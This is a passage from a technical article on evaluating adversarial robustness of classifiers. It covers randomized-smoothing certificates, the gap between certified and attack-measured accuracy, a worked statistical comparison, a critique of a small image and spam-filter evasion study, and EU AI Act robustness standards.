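Here $\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$ is the value below which a share $\underline{p}$ of the standard normal distribution lies. Step 2 needs new copies because the class that won in step 1 may have won partly by luck.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the network returns "cat" for 99,100 of the 100,000 copies. The lower bound is then about 0.99. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.326, the certified radius is $0.5 \times 2.326$, or about 1.16. An attacker limited to that radius could change one pixel value by its full range or 1,000 values by about 9 steps out of 255 each. The noise is far larger, with a typical $\ell_2$ size of $0.5\sqrt{3072}$, or about 28, on a CIFAR-10 image.

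The guarantee holds because a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues worked out which network would lose the most votes from a shift of size $s$. Even for that network, the probability of "cat" stays at or above

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}) - \frac{s}{\sigma}\Big).$$

For a shift of 1.0 in the example, the guaranteed share is $\Phi(0.326)$, or 63%, so "cat" still has a majority. The share falls to 50% at a shift of 1.16, which is the certified radius. An earlier paper, *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018), gives a radius of only about 0.95 for the same probabilities. Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius can't be improved without knowing more about the network, though a particular network may be robust well beyond it.

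The proof doesn't depend on the network's design, so smoothing works with much larger networks than exact verification does. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Allowing for such errors with Cohen and colleagues' formula lowers their certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to about 48%. Testing on only 500 images adds more uncertainty than that.

### Abstentions and the limit on the radius

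An abstention counts against certified accuracy. The smoothed classifier can also abstain when it only predicts a label, without certifying it. Developers then use fewer noisy copies of each input to save time, and the classifier abstains if the vote among the copies is too close. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can make the classifier abstain inside the certified radius. After the shift of 1.0 in the example, "cat" might have only 63% of the votes. With 100 copies and two competing classes, one class needs at least 67 votes for the classifier to answer at the same 0.1% error level, so it would often abstain. The certificate rules out a different majority class but not an abstention. If an abstention is as useful to the attacker as an evasion, the certified radius is too large.

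The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. Even if the network returns "cat" for all $n$ copies, the lower bound is only $0.001^{1/n}$, since a slightly smaller probability could still have produced a perfect run. For $\sigma = 0.5$, the largest possible radius is:

| Noisy copies | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

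Increasing the number of noisy copies per image from 100,000 to a million takes ten times the computation but raises the largest certifiable radius by only 14%. With 100,000 copies, Cohen and colleagues already needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image.

### What more noise costs

More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. These are Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10:

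| Noise $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

Clean accuracy falls by 36 points from the lowest noise level to the highest. At a radius of 0.5, doubling $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 0.50 raises certified accuracy by one point and lowers clean accuracy by 11 points, a poor trade for anyone who needs only that radius.

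With 100,000 copies, the certified radius can't exceed $3.81\sigma$, which is 0.46 for $\sigma = 0.12$. A certificate at 0.5 is therefore impossible however robust the model is, so the zeros don't mean that an attacker could evade the model on every image.

The original network also has to classify noisy images accurately. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that certified accuracy drops sharply if the network has trained only on clean images, while training on noisy ones lowers clean accuracy. Although smoothing works in theory with any classifier, developers usually can't get useful certificates by applying it to a finished model.

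### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate applies to one distance measure. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by that much, for a total $\ell_2$ distance of up to $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255$, or 1.74. None of the smoothed classifiers in the table certifies more than 14% of images even at a radius of 1.5. The equivalent $\ell_\infty$ guarantee is weaker for larger images. The radius of 1.16 guarantees protection against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.8/255 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Lyu and colleagues cite proofs that this problem is unavoidable for a large family of noise distributions. Rotations and crops usually fall outside all of these budgets.

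Certificates also apply to one input at a time, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) emphasises. A certified accuracy of 43% on a test set doesn't certify any new image. A user can run the certification procedure on a new image and get a radius, but won't know whether the classifier's prediction is correct. If new images are blurrier than the test images, the share with a correct, certified prediction may be much lower.

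A certificate is also valid only if the classifier that runs meets the proof's assumptions. Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires the same $\sigma$ for every input. Lyu and colleagues describe later methods whose certificates are unsound because they choose $\sigma$ separately for each test image, so an attacker who changes the image can also change $\sigma$. Some Lipschitz networks have a similar weakness because their training only pushes each layer's Lipschitz constant towards 1 without enforcing it. If 100 layers each had a constant of 1.001 instead of 1, the bound on the whole network would be 1.105, and a radius calculated with $L = 1$ could be about 10% too large.

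Attacks can reveal some of these faults. If a valid attack changes a certified prediction within the certified radius, the proof or the code is wrong, except for the small chance of error in randomized smoothing. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) includes such a check, and robustness under attack exceeded certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 points. The check is fairly weak because the attack used adversarial examples made for another model. The figure for robustness under attack also covers only inputs that the detector classified correctly before the attack, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

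### The gap in current results

The closest match between recent certified and attack-measured results is for $\ell_2$ changes on CIFAR-10. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled up a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and trained it with extra synthetic images. It has the highest certified accuracy of the Lipschitz networks they compare, and RobustBench's top $\ell_2$ entry has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack in Bunzel's July 2026 survey:

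| Model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 55.8% at 0.42 | not reported |
| MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 (2024) | 95.51% | not reported | 87.28% at 0.5 |

LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8% is for a budget slightly below 0.5. Its certified accuracy at 0.5 cannot be higher, so the gap at that budget is at least 31 points.

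Smoothing might narrow the gap. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* concludes that smoothing has so far given better certified accuracy than verification and exact certificates. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of images in 2019, while the largest LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. But LipNeXt's guarantee has no statistical error, and computing it takes only one run of the network per image.

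Either model could be more robust despite the 31-point gap, because the possible ranges of their robust accuracy overlap. LipNeXt's robust accuracy at 0.42 is between 55.8% and its clean accuracy of 92.7%, and the MeanSparse network's at 0.5 is between 0% and 87.28%. AutoAttack has also overestimated MeanSparse's robustness on two other leaderboards. Adversarial training has withstood years of attacks, so the MeanSparse network's true robust accuracy is very unlikely to be near zero, but that is a judgement from experience, not a proof.

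Ranking the two figures directly would penalise LipNeXt for having a proof. The gap may come partly from evading inputs that AutoAttack missed on one model, partly from robustness that the proof did not establish on the other, and partly from a real difference between the models. A fair comparison would require attacking both models at the same budget, with attacks suited to each, and reporting certificates for both where they exist. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports both kinds of figure for the same networks, using accuracy under attack as an upper bound on what complete verification could certify.

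One model's certified accuracy can show that it is more robust than another model only if it exceeds the other model's measured accuracy under attack. Suppose a smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 43% on a test set at a radius of 0.5, and an attack with the same budget reduces an undefended baseline's accuracy to 5%. The defence then adds at least 38 percentage points of robust accuracy on those images, barring the small chance that smoothing's certification is wrong. A stronger attack on the baseline could only increase that minimum.

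## A comparison worked from raw counts to a report

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much a new defence protects an image classifier and how much it lowers clean accuracy. The baseline has the same architecture, training data and training recipe as the defended model, but not the defence. The evaluator draws 1,000 test images at random and lets the attacker change any pixel value by up to 8/255. The numbers in this example are invented but realistic in size.

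The evaluator first runs both models on the unaltered images:

| | Defended model right | Defended model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline right** | 845 | 105 |
| **Baseline wrong** | 25 | 25 |

The baseline is right on 950 images and the defended model on 870. A white-box attack then evades the baseline on all 950, so it needs no second attack. The defended model faces a white-box attack adapted to the defence and also a black-box attack, each on the 870 images it got right:

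| | Black-box attack fails | Black-box attack evades |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box attack fails** | 530 | 30 |
| **White-box attack evades** | 60 | 250 |

### From the counts to the published table

The defended model still classifies 560 images correctly under the white-box attack and 590 under the black-box attack, but only 530 images are in both groups. Its measured robust accuracy is therefore 530 of 1,000, or 53.0%, with a Wilson interval of 49.9% to 56.1%. The attacks overturned 340 of its 870 correct answers, an evasion rate of 39.1%.

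The clean-accuracy gap is 87.0 − 95.0, or −8.0 points. Both models classified the same images, so its standard error depends on the 130 images where only one of them was right:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{1000}\sqrt{105 + 25 - \frac{80^2}{1000}} \approx 0.0111.$$

That is 1.11 points, which gives an interval of −10.2 to −5.8. Clean accuracy did fall, and the loss could plausibly be anywhere from about six to ten points.

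The defence loses 8.0 points on clean images and gains 53.0 on attacked ones. If all errors cost the same, the break-even share of attacked inputs is

$$q^* = \frac{8.0}{8.0 + 53.0} \approx 13.1\%.$$

At that share, both models are right on 82.5% of all inputs. The two ends of the interval for the clean-accuracy gap give break-even shares of 9.9% and 16.1%. If an error on an attacked input does ten times as much harm as one on a clean input, the break-even share falls to 1.5%.

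The published table needs only a few rows:

| | Baseline | Defended model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.0% (93.5 to 96.2) | 87.0% (84.8 to 88.9) | −8.0 points (−10.2 to −5.8) |
| Accuracy under white-box attack | 0.0% | 56.0% | +56.0 points |
| Accuracy under black-box attack | not run | 59.0% | – |
| Robust accuracy, all attacks run | 0.0% (0 to 0.4) | 53.0% (49.9 to 56.1) | +53.0 points |
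| Evasion rate | 100% (950 of 950) | 39.1% (340 of 870) | −60.9 points |
| Break-even share, equal error costs | | | 13.1% |

The intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of images, but not for variation between training runs, since the evaluator trained each model once, or for a stronger attack, which could only lower the 53.0%.

Before publishing, the evaluator should explain why only the black-box attack succeeded on 30 of the images. A white-box attacker could have used the same altered images, so the white-box attack missed at least 30 evading inputs. The evaluator should double the white-box attack's steps, add restarts and inspect those 30 images one by one. If the attack still fails on them, the gradient is probably misleading for those images, and perhaps also for some of the 530 that survived.

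### More flattering numbers from the same data

Reporting 56.0%, the accuracy under the stronger of the two attacks, would overstate the model's robust accuracy on these 1,000 images. The evaluator already has altered versions of 30 more images that the model gets wrong, so it provably fails on at least 470. Although 56.0% lies just inside the interval for robust accuracy, that doesn't justify reporting it, because the interval describes how the result might vary with other images.

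The model's average accuracy across the two attacks is 57.5%. That would be its expected accuracy against an attacker who picked one of the two at random, but a real attacker would try both.

Dividing by only the 870 images that the model classified correctly before any attack gives even higher rates. Under the black-box attack alone, the model still classifies 590 of those 870 correctly, or 67.8%. This is a valid survival rate for that attack, but it is not robust accuracy, because it leaves out the 130 images that the model gets wrong without any attack.

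These choices barely affect whether to use the defence, since even 57.5% lowers the break-even share only to 12.2%. They matter more when comparing it with another defence. A defence that scores 55.0% under the same combined attacks is more robust on these images than this model, but would seem less robust if this model's score were reported as 56.0% or 57.5%.

### Reading a small study the same way

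In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) compared evasion of an image classifier and a text classifier. They presented it at a regional computing symposium in March 2026, and it appeared online in October. It is an educational study that proposes no new attack and offers its one image defence only as an illustration, so it would be unfair to judge it as a claim of security. Its numbers are still useful for practice because the paper gives enough detail to check them.

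#### The image experiment

The image classifier is a small neural network trained for two passes on MNIST and tested on all 10,000 test images. Hummel and colleagues attacked it with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD at six budgets, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Accuracy at a budget of | 0 (clean) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under FGSM | 98.63% | 97.67% | 95.03% | 84.62% | 60.20% | 27.89% | 1.72% |
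| Under PGD | 98.63% | 97.58% | 93.90% | 75.14% | 32.47% | 6.02% | 0.41% |

The results pass the basic checks. Accuracy falls as the budget grows, PGD lowers it more than the single-step attack at every budget, and it is near zero at the largest budget. These results are good evidence for one of the paper's two main conclusions, that this undefended network is easy to evade despite its high clean accuracy.

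The exact figures in the middle of the table are less certain. PGD moved each pixel value by 0.01 per step, or up to 0.20 over 20 steps. At a budget of 0.15, that is enough to take a black pixel to the edge of its permitted range, but it leaves few steps to correct any in the wrong direction. A run with 40 steps would have shown whether 32.47% was close to the lowest accuracy PGD could reach.

Hummel and colleagues repeated the attack from five random starts at this budget, and accuracy varied only from 32.36% to 32.54%. They could have got a better estimate from the same runs by counting an image as misclassified if any of the five attacks on it succeeded. Because they trained only one network, the small spread is not evidence about others.

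The defence reduces each image to 16 levels of brightness. It raised accuracy at a budget of 0.15 from 32.47% to 46.56%, but Hummel and colleagues tested it only on images that PGD had made against the undefended network. The 46.56% is therefore accuracy under a transferred attack, and an attack adapted to the rounding might lower it further. They also give no clean accuracy for the defended network, so readers cannot calculate a clean-accuracy gap or a break-even share. The loss in clean accuracy may well be tiny, since most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white and rounding barely changes them, but measuring it would have taken only one more run.

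The paper's PGD results suggest that the gain may come mainly from shrinking the attacker's changes. If the 16 levels are evenly spaced, they are about 0.067 apart, and a black pixel that the attack has raised by 0.15 gets rounded down to 0.133. Linear interpolation between the PGD results at 0.10 and 0.15 gives an accuracy of about 47% at 0.133, almost exactly what the defence achieved.

If that is right, the benefit depends on the budget. At 0.17, the same rounding would enlarge a black pixel's change to 0.20. The undefended network's accuracy would be about 22% at 0.17, again by interpolation, but only 6% at 0.20, so the defence could lower accuracy. Testing the defence at several budgets would show whether this estimate is right. The gain was at least 14 points in all five runs at 0.15, but repeating the test at that budget doesn't show how the defence performs at others.

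#### The text experiment

For the text classifier, Hummel and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, to separate spam from ordinary text messages. The test set has 558 messages, of which 71 are spam. The classifier caught 66 of the spam messages and wrongly flagged 2 of the 487 ordinary ones, for an accuracy of 98.75%. The separate rates are more informative than accuracy, because a filter that never flagged anything would be 87.3% accurate. The true positive rate (TPR) is 93.0%, with an interval of 84.6% to 97.0%, and the false positive rate (FPR) is 0.4%.

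The robustness test was much smaller. Hummel and colleagues applied three fixed edits in turn to a "small set" of spam messages, whose size they don't report. They replaced some letters with digits, added spaces, and appended a harmless phrase such as "Thanks for your time." No message's classification changed from spam to not spam.

The filter missed one message in its original form but caught it after the letter substitutions. A clean-up step meant to undo such edits then made the filter miss it again. This message doesn't belong in an evasion rate, because the filter was wrong about it before the attack.

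The paper mentions a fifth example, so there were at least five messages. If there were exactly five, the filter initially caught four of them, and zero evasions in four tries is compatible with a true evasion rate as high as 53%. Applying the same edits to all 66 detected messages would have taken little computation, and zero evasions there would have lowered the upper limit to about 4.4%, though only for these edits. Hummel and colleagues recommend, as their next step, a larger test that counts such changes.

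The weakest claim is the comparison between the two experiments. The abstract calls vulnerability "strongly modality-dependent", meaning that it differs between images and text. But the researchers attacked the image network by using its gradients to find its weaknesses, while they tested the text filter with edits that weren't fitted to it. This difference in attacks could explain the whole difference in results. Comparing images with text would require an optimised attack on both classifiers, or a few fixed changes for both, such as blurring a picture and misspelling a word. The paper cites earlier work in which optimised attacks fooled language models of the same family, and says that its result doesn't show text classifiers to be broadly robust.

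### What to release with the results

Anyone with the models and the altered inputs could answer several of these questions in minutes. Carlini and colleagues consider releasing code and trained models one of the most useful ways to get an evaluation corrected eventually, since even careful evaluations can contain subtle errors. They regard the source code as the definitive description of a defence, because a paper rarely has room for every detail. Evaluators should release the same model they tested, because retraining gives a slightly different network, and nobody can then tell whether a different result comes from a better attack or from the new weights.

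A complete release contains:

- the threat model, including what the attacker knows about any randomness in the defence
- the list of test items and how the evaluator chose them
- the weights of both the defended model and the baseline, with the training code
- the attack code, the name and version of any library, and every setting, such as step size, number of steps, restarts and loss
- the altered inputs, so that others can check them against the budget
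- each model's answer on each item, before and after each attack
- for a detector or a model that may decline to answer, the scores and the threshold

Carlini and colleagues also ask for installation instructions that list all dependencies, and for a single command that runs the whole defence on one input. Developers tend to write code that evaluates thousands of images quickly, but someone checking the defence needs a simple, correct version first.

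The attack settings should include the amount of computation. Cinà and colleagues count every run of the model and every gradient computation, because a step count omits the extra restarts or tuning that some attacks use. Their software also keeps the best altered input an attack finds, while many libraries return the one from the last step. In those libraries, an attack that finds an evading input at step 60 but loses it by step 100 would count as a failure.

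The per-item results are the easiest part to publish. For the worked comparison, they fit in a file with 1,000 rows, from which anyone could recompute the whole table. Readers could also calculate figures that the table leaves out, such as the defended model's evasion rate on the common set of 845 images. From the totals alone, that rate could be between 37.3% and 40.2%, depending on how many of the 25 images that only the defended model got right were misclassified under attack.

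Working malware and successful jailbreaks are exceptions to full release because publishing them could help attackers. An evaluator can still publish the verdict on each item and give the altered inputs to researchers on request.

### What European law and standards ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against "adversarial examples or model evasion". The article sets no numerical threshold and doesn't specify which attacks to test against, so it can't be used to determine whether the 53.0% in the worked comparison would be enough.

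The EU AI Act also uses different terms from researchers. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while evasion comes under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) connects the two vocabularies by distinguishing adversarial from non-adversarial robustness. A provider who tested only with blurred or noisy images would have evidence about the robustness paragraph but very little about the cybersecurity one.

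These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I.

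Those standards matter because a provider who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the rules it covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the version of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) updated on 21 October 2026. By then only one standard for high-risk systems was out. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for a provider's quality management system, so it isn't a method for measuring robustness.

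The draft standard closest to the subject is CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on the cybersecurity of AI systems. It went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. Its contents list has clauses on choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, acceptance criteria and documentation, much as a good research evaluation would cover. But adversarial testing takes up only about a page, so the draft is unlikely to specify details such as restarts or sample sizes. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which excludes many changes that real attackers make, although its separate definition of model evasion has no such limit.

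Accuracy and robustness were originally meant to share one standard, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Since August 2026, DIN has listed them as separate projects. The split could make it easier to report accuracy or robustness alone, unless each standard refers to the other. Until the standards are finished, providers have only non-binding help, such as the robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, which still refers to the combined draft.

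The ISO/IEC draft 24029-3 covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It presents them as a way to explore many inputs and reinforce other assessments. That role is sensible because random sampling cannot replace testing with an attack.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the planned European standards are too general to tell providers which tests and metrics to use. It proposes adding layers of more specific standards, because what counts as robust depends on the use, the data and the model. For the worked comparison, such a standard would have to specify whether changes of 8/255 are the right threat to test. A provider of a face-recognition system for a border gate might instead need to test the system against printed masks, make-up and blended passport photos, and report the false-positive rate at which the gate will operate.
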